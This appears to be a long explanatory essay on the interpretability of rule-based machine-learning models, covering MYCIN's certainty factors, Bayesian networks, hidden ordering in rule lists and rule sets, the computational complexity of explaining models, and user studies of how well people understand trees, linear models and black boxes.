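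The method fails because it assumes that the draws are independent even when we know only that the conclusion is false. They are independent once we know which jar it is, but "not jar 1" could mean jar 2 or jar 3. If the jar isn't jar 1, the probability of a black bean is 1/2 before any draws. After a white bean is drawn, jar 2 is the only alternative left, and the probability of a black bean falls to 0.

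With only two jars, "not jar 1" means jar 2, and the problem disappears. Heckerman and Horvitz give an example in which one jar has one white ball and two black, and the other has two white and one black. If you put each ball back after drawing it, a white draw always halves the odds of the first jar, so its certainty factor for that jar is always −0.5. They report that the method breaks down whenever two or more pieces of evidence bear on three or more competing hypotheses. Medical diagnosis is usually like this, because a doctor has to choose among many diseases.

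MYCIN's developers introduced certainty factors partly to avoid the unrealistic independence assumptions of the simplest probabilistic models. Those models assume that pieces of evidence are independent given each hypothesis, which is true in the jelly bean example. Heckerman points out that certainty factors need a stronger assumption, which is false in that example.

We can write a rule for each sequence of draws, such as "if the first bean was white and this one is black, it is jar 1". But two draws already require six rules about jar 1, two for the first bean and four for the second. D'Ambrosio instead writes the rules from the jar to the bean, such as "if this is jar 1, the probability of a white bean is 1/2". These rules are correct for any number of draws in any order. D'Ambrosio's program gives jar 2 a probability of 0.67 after one white bean and 0.80 after two. However, the program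 has to calculate these answers, so nobody can read them directly from a rule.

### The alarm and the earthquake

The rules in the Mr Holmes example give a wrong answer once the alarm has a second possible cause. Holmes remembers that an earthquake can set it off, and he turns on the radio. Heckerman adds a rule from a radio report to an earthquake (0.9998) and another from an earthquake to the alarm (0.95). Both are reasonable on their own. But if we chain them with the rule from the alarm to a burglary, a radio report of an earthquake becomes evidence for a burglary with a factor of 0.9998 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94. That is as strong as the evidence from the two phone calls, yet the report should make a burglary less likely, because an earthquake would explain the alarm.

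Heckerman and Horvitz say that the earthquake tends to "explain away" the alarm. The size of the effect depends on the probabilities. In a common textbook version, a burglary happens on one night in 1,000 and an earthquake, independently, on one night in 500. The alarm rings on 94% of nights with only a burglary, 29% with only an earthquake, 95% with both and 0.1% with neither.

In a million nights, the alarm rings about 940 times when there is a burglary, 579 times when there is only an earthquake and 997 times when there is neither. The probability of a burglary, given the alarm, is therefore 940/2,516, or about 0.37. If Holmes also knows there has been an earthquake, only the 2,000 nights with an earthquake are relevant. About two of them also have a burglary, and the alarm rings on 1.9 of those on average. It rings on 579 of the nights with only an earthquake, so the probability of a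 burglary falls to 1.9/581, or about 0.003.

Suppose an auditor tests the rule "if the alarm rings, the probability of a burglary is 0.37" against every night when the alarm rang. The rule will pass, even though its probability is more than 100 times too high for the nights that also had an earthquake.

Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary, with a factor of −0.7, is not enough. If the alarm hasn't rung, an earthquake has no bearing on whether there was a burglary, and the new rule would wrongly lower Holmes's estimate. Heckerman, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, identifies two principles that hold for logical rules but fail here. The first is that it doesn't matter how we came to believe the rule's condition. The chain from the earthquake to the burglary breaks it, because the alarm is evidence of a burglary only if something else hasn't explained it. The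 second is that it doesn't matter what else we know, and the added rule breaks that one.

Writing a rule for every combination of observations would give correct answers, but the number of rules doubles with each new yes-or-no observation. Three observations need eight rules, and ten need 1,024. Such a list would also make it hard for Holmes to see that earthquakes and burglaries both set off alarms.

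Heckerman and Horvitz believed that every other scheme for adding uncertainty to ordinary rules had similar limits. MYCIN's developers had acknowledged that many of its rules were not semantically modular.

### What Bayesian networks preserve

Heckerman and Horvitz's own proposal was to use Bayesian networks, which have a weaker kind of modularity. Once we know the values of a variable's parents, its probability doesn't depend on any other variable except those further down the arrows. This is what allows us to multiply one entry from each table, as in the earlier alarm example:

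P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ given its parents) × … × P(xₙ given its parents).

In Holmes's network, arrows run from burglary and earthquake to the alarm, from the earthquake to the radio report and from the alarm to the phone call. The alarm's table has a row for each combination of burglary and earthquake, so it covers the case the rules could not handle.

Suppose Holmes realises that it is 1 April and that he played a prank on his neighbour a year ago. He adds a variable for April Fools' Day, with an arrow to the phone call. He has to re-estimate the phone call's table, because the call may now be a prank, but the other existing tables stay the same. If he had written a rule for every combination of observations, he would now need twice as many rules.

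An auditor can check each table separately. For the row "earthquake but no burglary", she needs only the records of such nights, to see how often the alarm rang. She can also check each missing arrow, which represents an assumption of independence. There is no arrow from the burglary to the phone call, which means assuming that, once Holmes knows whether the alarm rang, a burglary doesn't change the probability of the call. Heckerman and Horvitz point out that this assumption would be wrong if the neighbour might be the thief.

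If every table is exact and every independence claim is true, all the network's answers are correct. In practice, tables contain small errors, and the auditor can't tell from a table how much they matter. Suppose someone enters 1% for false alarms in the textbook network when the true figure is 0.1%. The entry is off by less than one percentage point, but the probability of a burglary, given the alarm, drops from 0.37 to 0.08. The auditor has to run the calculation through the whole network to discover this. She also has to consider the whole graph to notice a missing variable, since the other tables wouldn't show that Holmes had forgotten about April Fools' Day.

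The direction of the arrows also affects how long a check stays valid. Heckerman argues that the probability of an effect given its cause tends to be stable, while the probability of a cause given its effect changes with how common the cause is. If burglaries became ten times as frequent, the probability of a burglary given the alarm would rise from 0.37 to 0.86 in the textbook network. A rule from the alarm to a burglary would need a new probability, as would every rule for a combination that included the alarm. In the network, Holmes would change only the overall burglary rate.

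This modularity helps less when a variable has many parents. A variable with ten yes-or-no parents has a table with 1,024 rows, and there may be few records for most of them.

### The hidden condition in a rule list

MYCIN's numbers came from experts, but algorithms that learn rule lists get theirs by counting past cases. The order of the rules determines which cases count towards each number. Suppose the records behind the invented reoffending list include 100 people under 21. Forty of them have more than three prior arrests, so they match the first rule. Police rearrested 28 of those 40 and 12 of the other 60. The second rule counts only those 60, so it reads "under 21: 0.20" (12/60). But the rate for everyone under 21 is (28 + 12)/100 = 0.40.

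The difference arises because the rule starts with "otherwise", so its full condition is "under 21 and no more than three prior arrests". An auditor who forgot this and tested the rule on all 100 people would find a rate twice as high as the one in the list and report a fault that wasn't there.

The list has syntactic modularity because the court could delete the first rule and the software would still run. But Adam, who is 19 and has five prior arrests, would then get 0.20 instead of 0.70. The second rule would now apply to everyone under 21, and its 0.20 would be wrong because the true rate for that group is 0.40. If the court instead moved the second rule to the top and recalculated its probability, everyone under 21 would get 0.40, including Adam and Ben, who has one prior arrest.

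This is a milder problem than MYCIN's. Only one rule applies to each person, so the list never combines two numbers, and 0.20 is correct for the people who reach the second rule. An auditor can still check the rules one at a time if she tests each on the people who reach it. This gets harder as the list gets longer, because changing the third of 20 rules can affect all 17 below it.

### Rule sets without a hidden order

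Yang and van Leeuwen (2024) argue in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* that most rule sets have a hidden order, even though their rules appear unordered. In their example, one rule gives flights in winter snow a 72% chance of delay, and another gives evening flights from large hubs a 35% chance. A flight that leaves a large hub at 18:30 on a snowy 20 December matches both rules.

Many methods settle such conflicts by ranking the rules, for example by accuracy, and using the highest-ranked one that matches. If the snow rule ranks higher, the hub rule means "35%, unless a higher-ranked rule also applies". Readers can see which rules come first in a rule list, but the text of a ranked rule set shows neither the ranking nor the overlaps. Such conflicts are common. In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) found that well-known toolkits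 learn rule sets whose rules contradict each other for some inputs.

A hidden ranking can also make an explanation incomplete. Yang imagines a model that diagnoses flu because the patient has a fever. If a higher-ranked rule assigns dysentery to patients with blood in the stool, the absence of blood is part of the reason for the flu diagnosis, although the flu rule doesn't include it.

Some rule sets avoid conflicts because all their rules give the same answer, as in Rudin's lending example, where every rule leads to a refusal. But to explain why the bank granted a loan, we have to show that no rule matched.

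Yang and van Leeuwen designed their rule sets to have no order. They estimate each rule's probability from everyone who matches it, whether or not other rules match too. For a person who matches several rules, they pool the groups those rules cover. In the reoffending example, suppose there are also 60 people aged 21 or over with more than three prior arrests, and police arrested 42 of them again. The two unordered rules are "more than three prior arrests: 0.70" and "under 21: 0.40". Adam matches both, so his probability is (28 + 12 + 42)/160, or about 0.51.

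| Group | People | Actual rate | Rule list | Unordered rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 21, more than three arrests (Adam) | 40 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Under 21, three arrests or fewer (Ben) | 60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 21 or over, more than three arrests | 60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

An auditor can now test "under 21: 0.40" on everyone under 21, with no hidden condition. But the predictions for Adam and Ben are much worse than the rule list's. The rule is true of people under 21 on average, but Ben's short record is still relevant to his own risk. Removing the order makes a rule easier to check but doesn't make it semantically modular in Heckerman and Horvitz's sense.

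Yang and van Leeuwen could have given the overlap its own rate, which would be correct for Adam. They didn't because overlaps often contain too few cases for a reliable rate, and because a rule would then no longer describe everyone who matches it. Instead, their learning method discourages overlaps between rules with different probabilities. It scores a model by the number of bits needed to write down the rules and then record the outcomes using the model's probabilities. In the example, the unordered rules need about 12 more bits to record the outcomes of these 160 people than the actual group rates would. This penalty grows with the number of people, while the number of bits needed to add a condition to a rule hardly changes. With enough data, the method should therefore select a rule such as "under 21 and no more than three prior arrests: 0.20", which states the condition that the list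 leaves implicit.

The design makes exceptions harder to express. In an earlier version, a narrow rule that lay entirely inside a broader one took precedence. The revised version pools the cases that match either rule. These are the same cases that match the broader rule alone, so the narrow rule has no effect on the prediction.

In tests against other rule-based methods on 31 datasets, the unordered rule sets had the highest AUC on 11, as did an older method that averages the probabilities of overlapping rules. They also had the fewest conditions on 16, excluding rivals whose AUC was more than 0.1 lower. On a diabetes dataset, they used 6 conditions on average and reached an AUC of 0.75, while a standard decision tree used about 700 and reached 0.67. Yang reports that when several rules matched a case, choosing one at random made little difference to the AUC, which suggests that the penalty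 on disagreement works.

Unordered rule sets can still be large. On one dataset with 12 possible outcomes, the model had 687 conditions. Each of these rule sets also has a final "else" rule for people who match no other rule, and an auditor has to read all the others to find out whom it covers.

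## How hard is it to work out why a rule-based model gave its answer?

Anyone can follow a short rule list to its answer. It can be harder to say which facts about a person produced that answer. Suppose a bank uses this invented list:

1. If the applicant has a short credit history and a bad past trade, refuse the loan.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant has no recent delinquency, grant it.
3. Otherwise, refuse it.

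Carla has a short history, a bad trade and a recent delinquency. The bank refuses her under rule 1, which applies because of her short history and bad trade. That is only part of the explanation, because her delinquency was enough for a refusal on its own. If she cleared up the bad trade, she would fall through to rule 3 and the bank would still refuse her. To get the loan, she has to fix the delinquency and one of the other two problems.

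Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, analyse a list of this form ("decision list" is another name for a rule list). They look for abductive explanations, which are minimal sets of input values that guarantee the model's output whatever the other inputs are. Formally, let f be the model and v the case to be explained. A set S of inputs is sufficient if f(x) = f(v) for every possible case x that has the same values as v on S. S is an abductive explanation if it is sufficient and removing any member would make it insufficient.

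Carla's refusal has two abductive explanations. One is her short history together with her bad trade, and the other is her delinquency. The second is smaller, but both are minimal because neither would still explain the refusal if we dropped anything from it.

### A tree with a condition too many

In a decision tree, the natural explanation is the path from the top of the tree to the leaf. The path is always sufficient, because every case that meets its conditions ends at the same leaf. But some of the conditions may make no difference. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, use a small textbook tree that predicts whether someone will read a post:

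- If the post is long, the person skips it.
- If it is short and starts a new thread, the person reads it.
- If it is a short follow-up by a known author, the person reads it.
- If it is a short follow-up by an unknown author, the person skips it.

The path for a short follow-up by a known author has three conditions. To find an abductive explanation, we try dropping each in turn. If we drop "short", the post could be long, and the person would skip it. If we drop "known author", it could be a short follow-up by a stranger, which the person would also skip. We can drop "follow-up" because the person also reads short posts by known authors in new threads. The abductive explanation is therefore "short, by a known author".

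A computer can do this quickly, even for a large tree. It drops each condition in turn and checks whether the remaining ones still rule out every leaf with a different answer. For a path of ten conditions and 1,000 such leaves, this takes at most 10,000 leaf checks.

Almost all the conditions on a path can be redundant. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with at least one of ten problems, and its tree tests for them one at a time. An applicant who has only the tenth problem gets a path with ten conditions, nine of them about problems she doesn't have, although the tenth alone guarantees the refusal. Changing the order of the tests only gives the long path to a different applicant. Izza and colleagues prove that for some models every possible tree has such a path.

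Redundant conditions also occur in trees from methods that search for the best small tree. *No silver bullet* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2023) examines one such tree for tic-tac-toe. One of its paths has five conditions, but two of them guarantee the answer for all eight combinations of the other three. The paper also measures redundancy in trees learned from many datasets. On the worst-affected dataset for one commercial tool, about 60% of the conditions on a path were redundant on average.

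Izza and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't call trees interpretable if "interpretable" means giving short explanations. They worry that symptoms that made no difference to the answer might distract a doctor. A redundant path is still a true explanation, but it is longer than necessary. Carla's problem is worse, because the rule that applied to her could lead her to fix the wrong thing.

### Ranking models by the difficulty of questions

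*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposes comparing types of model by how much computation it takes to answer questions about them. The comparison uses standard classes of problems from computer science. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, as it can check a completed sudoku. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Most researchers believe that no fast method solves every case of such a problem, but nobody has proved it.

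In this framework, one type of model is strictly more interpretable than another for a given question if the question falls into an easier class for the first type. The results below are for models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs.

| Question about a case | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these facts guarantee the output? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Would some set of at most k facts guarantee it? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
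| Would changing at most k facts alter it? | P | P | NP-complete |
| How many cases that share these facts get a "yes"? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The class coNP is the counterpart of NP for problems where a computer can quickly check a counterexample. Researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ is harder than NP and that #P, which concerns counting solutions, is harder still.

All four questions are easier to answer for trees than for neural networks. Three are easier for linear models than for neural networks, and counting is equally hard for both. Neither trees nor linear models are easier overall. To find the smallest sufficient set in a linear model, we add the largest contributions first. Suppose a bank refuses applicants with 4 points or more, and one applicant has problems worth 3, 2, 1 and 1. If nothing can subtract points, the 3 and the 2 together guarantee a refusal, and no single problem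 does. In a tree, dropping conditions one by one gives a set that can't be reduced further, but a smaller set may exist, and looking for it is NP-complete. Counting is easier in a tree than in a linear model, because we can add up the cases that reach each "yes" leaf.

The tie between linear models and neural networks on counting matters little for point-scoring systems, which use small whole-number weights. Barceló and colleagues show that counting is feasible for linear models with such weights. For other linear models, a computer can quickly and closely approximate the count, which is not possible for neural networks under standard assumptions.

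Barceló and colleagues don't claim that this is the right definition of interpretability, which most writers tie to human understanding. A linear model with 5,000 inputs does well in their ranking because a computer can easily sort 5,000 numbers. Experiments are needed to find out how people cope with such a model.

### Why rule lists come out worse than trees

Barceló and colleagues did not rank rule lists, but Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that no fast method can find an abductive explanation for every rule list unless P equals NP. Every rule list has an equivalent tree, and trees are easy to explain in this sense, but the tree can be too large to build quickly. For example, if a list has 20 rules for refusing a loan, each with two conditions that appear in no other rule, and a final rule that grants everyone else a loan, any equivalent tree has more than a million leaves.

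Turning a puzzle into a rule list shows where the difficulty comes from. The puzzle is to set many yes-or-no variables so that they satisfy a long series of constraints, such as "A or B or not C". Solving this kind of puzzle is NP-complete. For each constraint, we write a rule that gives "no" to any case that breaks it. The rule for the example above is "if not A, not B, and C, the answer is no". The last rule gives "yes" to everything else, so a case gets "yes" only if it solves the puzzle.

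Suppose we want an abductive explanation for a case that got "no". If the puzzle has no solution, the list gives "no" to every case, so no facts are needed to guarantee the answer and the explanation is empty. If the puzzle has a solution, the explanation must contain at least one fact. Anyone who could quickly explain every rule list could therefore quickly tell whether any puzzle of this kind has a solution. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva show that explaining rule sets, which have no order, is at least as hard.

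*No silver bullet* adds that even deciding whether any change to a case would alter a rule list's answer is NP-complete. In a tree, we only have to look for a leaf with a different answer. This limits Rudin's argument that an applicant with a readable model could see every change that would get her the loan, since she could do so with three rules but perhaps not with 300.

The same study describes a procedure that a person could follow by hand. It starts with the conditions of the rule that applied, then adds, for each earlier rule with a different answer, the first condition that the case fails. For Ben, who is 19 and has one prior arrest, applying the procedure to the reoffending list gives "under 21, with no more than three prior arrests", which is a correct abductive explanation. The procedure always gives a sufficient set of conditions, but on longer lists the set often includes redundant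 ones. For the worst-affected dataset, about half of the conditions were redundant on average.

### Clashing rules and spare conditions

Siala and colleagues ask when a person can read an abductive explanation straight from a rule set. One obstacle is negative overlap, where two rules with different answers can both match the same case. To check a pair of rules, we combine their conditions with known facts about the world and ask whether any possible case satisfies everything. Their example is deliberately artificial:

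1. If salary is above 0, size is not 140, age is over 10, colour is blue and weight is over 80, the answer is 1.
2. If salary is above 0 and size is 140, the answer is 1.
3. If salary is above 0 and weight is over 90, the answer is 1.
4. If size is over 120 and weight is under 85, the answer is 0.

No case can match both rules 3 and 4, because no weight is both over 90 and under 85. But a blue case with a salary, an age of 30, a size of 130 and a weight of 82 matches both rules 1 and 4, which give different answers.

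The other obstacle is redundancy. The example assumes that only people aged 18 or over have a salary, so "age is over 10" adds nothing to rule 1. "Size is not 140" is also redundant, because removing it would only make rule 1 match cases of size 140 as well, and rule 2 already gives those the same answer. Siala and colleagues call this second kind global redundancy, because we have to look at other rules to find it. The spare condition in the tree for posts is also globally redundant.

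They then tested models from common toolkits. Rule sets from Orange had 175 rules on average, and about half of all pairs of rules with different answers overlapped. The figure was 99% for Boomer, which combines many overlapping rules by design to improve accuracy. Decision trees have no overlap, since each case follows one path. But 175 of the 196 classification trees from scikit-learn, a widely used library, had globally redundant conditions, which made up about a third of the conditions in those trees. Of the 177 trees from a tool that searches for optimal ones, 135 had globally redundant conditions, which made up about 10% of their conditions.

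The overlap figures include any case that could exist, however unlikely. Half the pairs of rules may clash in principle even if few real applicants match both rules in a clashing pair. An auditor would also want to know how many people in the bank's records match such a pair.

If a rule set covers every case and has no redundant conditions or clashing rules, the rule that matches a case is itself an abductive explanation, and a person can read it directly. Developers can work towards this by removing redundant conditions and rewriting clashing rules.

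Post-hoc explanations can also contradict each other. Siala and colleagues tested Anchors, a method that explains a model's answer for one case with a rule meant to be sufficient for that answer. Across three datasets and four types of model, between 0.25% and 9.4% of pairs of rules with different answers could both apply to the same case. In each such pair, at least one rule doesn't guarantee its answer.

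### Several trees at once

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) applies Barceló and colleagues' framework to random forests and other models that combine many trees. In general, all the questions become hard, even if each tree is tiny. If the number of trees is small and fixed, most of the questions remain feasible to answer. The exception is finding the smallest sufficient set, which is already hard for a single tree.

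The number of trees matters so much because every answer combines one leaf from each tree. Three trees with 50 leaves each have at most 50³ = 125,000 combinations, which a computer can go through. A hundred such trees have up to 50¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁷⁰. Bassan and colleagues therefore suggest a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones when explanations matter. This advice is about computation, and a person may still find a deep tree hard to read.

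With linear models, checking a sufficient set is hard even when only two models vote together. The proof uses the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly a given total. One linear model can test whether the selected numbers add up to at least the total, and the other whether they add up to at most the total. The problem is hard only when the numbers have many digits, so the proof doesn't apply to a pair of point-scoring systems with small whole numbers.

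### When even the answer is hard to calculate

Calculating a Bayesian network's answer can be hard, whereas a rule list's answer is always easy to find, even if the list is hard to explain. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks, which means calculating the exact probability of something given the evidence, is NP-hard. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating this probability to within a guaranteed error is also NP-hard.

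We can see why by turning the constraint puzzle into a network. We give each of its variables a 50% chance of being true, then add variables that record whether each constraint holds and whether all of them do. The probability that all the constraints hold is above zero only if the puzzle has a solution. Every table in this network is small and easy to read, yet nobody knows a method that calculates that probability quickly for every puzzle.

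With 30 unknown yes-or-no variables, the direct method from the alarm example must add up more than a billion combinations. Better methods eliminate one variable at a time and are fast when the network has few loops. If every variable has at most one parent, inference is easy even in a large network. An auditor should therefore ask how the variables are connected as well as how many there are.

### What worst-case hardness leaves out

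All these results concern the hardest models of each type, so we can infer little from them about a list with five rules. If each rule has two yes-or-no conditions, the list uses at most ten inputs, and a computer can try all 1,024 combinations instantly. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva left methods such as Angelino and colleagues' out of their experiments, partly because these methods learn lists with only a couple of rules, the kind of list that Rudin recommends.

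The hardness proof for rule lists also depends on several rules sharing an answer. If every rule gives a different probability, as in the reoffending list, explaining the exact number is easy. The facts must guarantee that the case meets the conditions of its own rule and fails at least one condition of each earlier rule, and we can check each rule separately. The difficulty returns if we ask why the probability is above 0.50, because many rules may give a probability that high, or if we ask whether any change would bring it below 0.30. Auditors will often want to ask such questions, since courts and banks usually act on thresholds.

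In practice, computers can often find exact explanations quickly, even for long lists. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva translated the problem into logic and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to satisfy a set of constraints. They tested 360 learned lists with between 6 and 2,055 rules. For each list, the solver found every abductive explanation for every case in the dataset within half an hour on a laptop. Most cases had only one explanation. The average number of facts in an explanation ranged from 1 to 15.8, so some exact explanations were long. *No silver bullet* accepts that there are good reasons to use rule-based models, including that computers can explain them efficiently.

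The auditor then relies on the solver, and the largest of these problems had almost four million logical constraints. If the solver reports that some facts are not sufficient, it also gives a counterexample, which she can run through the model herself. If it reports that they are sufficient, she can't fully test the claim, because it covers every possible case. Many solvers can write out a proof for a separate program to check, but she still has to make sure that the translation into logic matches the model, which she can do rule by rule for a rule list.

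## Do people understand rule-based models better when tested?

How well people understand a model has to be tested separately from how long a computer takes to explain it. Researchers show people a model, or an explanation of one, and set them tasks with known right answers. People usually do well with trees and tables when they can look at the model while working out an output. Results are more mixed when they have to remember the rules or say which input matters most, and seeing a model's workings can even make it harder for them to correct its mistakes.

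### Working out the answer

The layout of a set of rules affects how easily people can use it. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, compared decision tables, binary trees, ordinary if-then rules and "oblique" rules, whose conditions test a weighted sum of several inputs. As a decision table, the invented reoffending list would look like this:

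| Prior arrests | Age | Probability of another arrest |
|---|---|---|
| More than three | Any | 0.70 |
| Three or fewer | Under 21 | 0.20 |
| Three or fewer | 21 or over | 0.10 |

*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment with business students who had never used any of the four formats being compared. The students classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with tables than with the other formats, and voted tables the easiest to use. This may be partly because every case matches exactly one row of such a table, so a reader never has to work out what "otherwise" covers. All four formats are rule-based, so the experiment can help a developer present rules but not choose between rules and a black box.

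Piltaver and colleagues asked 69 people 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves. They varied the number of leaves, the number of branches at each test and the depth of the deepest leaf needed to answer a question. The depth of that leaf mattered most. In the reoffending list, a question about Adam needs only the first test, while a question about a 45-year-old with no arrests needs both tests. The result supports Lipton's distinction between the size of a model and the length of a single calculation.

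Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) compared a decision tree, a logistic regression and a tiny neural network with three units in its middle layer in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They recruited 1,000 people online, had each person work with all three models, and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had made a full effort. They used artificial data with inputs named a, b, c and so on, so that nobody could guess the output from general knowledge.

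Participants first worked out a model's yes-or-no output for one input. The researchers then changed one of the input's values slightly and asked for the new output, without giving them space to redo the calculation. Someone guessing would get each question right half the time and both right a quarter of the time.

| Model | Right on the first input | Right after the change | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
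| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People did significantly better, in the statistical sense, with the tree than with either other model on every measure. They also did better with logistic regression than with the network after the change, when their answers about the network were no better than guesses, but the difference between those two models was not statistically significant on the first input. Some people needed more than half an hour to work through the network.

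The tree had an advantage partly because the other models required arithmetic. To use a tree, participants compared numbers and followed a line on a flow chart. The logistic regression worksheet required them to do multiplications such as −220 × −0.09, add the results, and then use a formula with a power in it. Point-scoring systems such as CHADS2 only require adding small whole numbers, so this experiment doesn't show that they are harder to use than trees.

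Nearly a quarter of the answers about trees were wrong, even though participants could see the whole tree. Accuracy fell as the number of steps rose. In one example, a computer needs 17 elementary operations to reach an answer five levels down and 32 for one ten levels down.

### Remembering the rules and changing the answer

A doctor who uses the same model every day will sometimes rely on memory. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested how well people can use two kinds of explanation from memory. They trained one neural network to classify mushrooms and another to classify wines, each from six attributes. They then explained each network post hoc, with either a small decision tree or a set of weights, and chose cases in which the explanations agreed with the network 90% of the time. A person who followed the explanation perfectly would therefore predict the network's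 output correctly in 90% of cases, and one who guessed would be right in 50%.

The experiment had 340 participants, some of whom saw both kinds of explanation. Participants predicted the network's output in 40 trials, sometimes with the explanation on the screen and sometimes without it. People who had learned the tree for mushrooms were right 78.7% of the time when they could see it and 63.9% when they couldn't. For wine, the figures were 74.8% and 63.9%. People who had learned the weights did about equally well with and without them.

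Interviews with 24 students in an earlier stage of the project suggest why. To follow a tree from memory, a person has to recall each attribute, its threshold and the test that comes next. One student remembered a threshold as 0.56 when it was 0.72. Students who had seen weights could manage with a rough idea of which way each attribute pushed the answer, and many ignored the exact numbers even when they could see them.

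Which explanation worked better also depended on the data. With the explanation visible, people predicted the mushroom network better from the tree (78.7%) than from the weights (65.6%). With the explanation hidden, people predicted the wine network better after learning the weights (72.3%) than after learning the tree (63.9%). Wine attributes have fairly steady effects, which weights can describe well. The mushroom data contain more unsteady effects, which a tree can describe with separate branches. The mushroom tree also had two fewer leaves than the wine tree, which may have helped.

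In another 40 trials, participants did a form of counterfactual simulation, in which they had to change one attribute to switch the network's output. They found this harder. For wine, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with trees. For mushrooms, the difference was not significant.

The poor result for the wine tree was partly due to the tree being only an approximation of the network. People who had learned the tree made smaller changes, probably because they were trying to move a value just past a threshold they remembered. That would be the right method if the tree were the model, but the network didn't always switch at the same point. An inherently interpretable model doesn't have this problem.

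### Correcting the model's mistakes

The asthma rule is the usual example of a mistake people can catch because they can read the model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing a model's workings helps people notice its bad predictions. Its four experiments had 3,800 participants in total and used linear models, not rules.

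Participants estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants could see the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same predictions for nearly all of them, so differences in people's answers must have come almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

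In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then estimated the prices of twelve more. Before each estimate, people with a model guessed what it would predict and then saw its actual prediction. Those who could see the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions. For ordinary apartments, though, they didn't follow the model any more closely than people whose eight-input model was hidden. Following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate, because the model's predictions were better on average than the participants' own.

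The last two apartments were meant to test whether people would notice a bad prediction. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there were. One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the second and third bathrooms added $700,000 to the prediction. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. For the other apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, there was no significant difference in how far people departed from the model's prediction. But people who could see the weights made larger errors in estimating its actual price, and people who had no model estimated it more accurately than those who had one.

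A second experiment, with 750 new participants and all prices divided by ten, gave nearly the same results, so unfamiliarity with New York prices doesn't explain the findings.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. One is that a screen full of numbers can distract people from the apartment itself, so they overlook its strange layout. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already seen. People who could see the weights correctly worked out that the model would predict a very high price, and that figure was still on the screen when they made their own estimate. People who couldn't see the weights often assumed the model would adjust for the odd layout, so they guessed that its prediction would be lower than it was and then anchored on that guess.

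In the third experiment, the 1,000 participants instead estimated all twelve prices before they heard about any model, and later saw their first estimate of each price beside the model's prediction. This time, people who could see the weights corrected the model's mistakes about as well as people who couldn't.

In the fourth experiment, 800 people used the two-input model without first having to guess its predictions, which removed one source of anchoring. Half also saw a red message when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who didn't get the message, those who could see the model's weights again corrected it less than those who couldn't. People who got the message corrected the model more, whether or not they could see the weights, and the difference between visible and hidden weights was no longer significant. A small difference may remain, since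 people with visible weights still seemed to correct the model slightly less for the more unusual of the two apartments.

The message was easy to write because the researchers knew which apartments were unusual. In a hospital or a bank, the system would have to detect unusual cases itself, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model for this. A simpler precaution is to have people record their own judgement before they see the model's prediction.

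These results may not apply to rule lists. A short list shows fewer numbers than a linear formula and requires no arithmetic, so it might distract people less. But a person who has just matched a case to a rule may feel that the question is settled. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that trees and rule lists could give different results and that researchers need to test them.

### Saying what a model relies on

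A teacher who uses a model to decide which students get extra help may have to explain its decisions to parents. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) reports two studies of people who might have to use and explain models at work, each with 168 participants. Participants in one study worked in schools and used models that predict which students will fail. Those in the other worked in real estate and used models that predict which houses are worth at least $645,000.

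Each participant saw one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear formula, and one black box, a random forest. Some also saw the forest's SHAP values, which are post-hoc estimates of how much each input contributed to a prediction. Participants predicted each model's output for one student or house and then named the input most important to the model overall. On average, they did no better with the interpretable models than with the black boxes on either task. They also rated the interpretable models as more confusing.

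People were worst at naming the most important input when the model was a tree. Many chose the input at the top or one at the bottom. The test at the top of a tree applies to every case, but another input may matter more overall if it appears in many branches below.

Several features of the design made the black boxes easier to understand than they would often be in practice. Everyone saw a ranking of the inputs by overall importance, which contained the answer to the second task. People with a plain black box saw only this ranking, so nothing else could distract them. The first task may also have been easy to solve with common sense. The school models used each student's past failures and absences, so a teacher who knows nothing about random forests can guess that the model will predict failure for a student with many of both.

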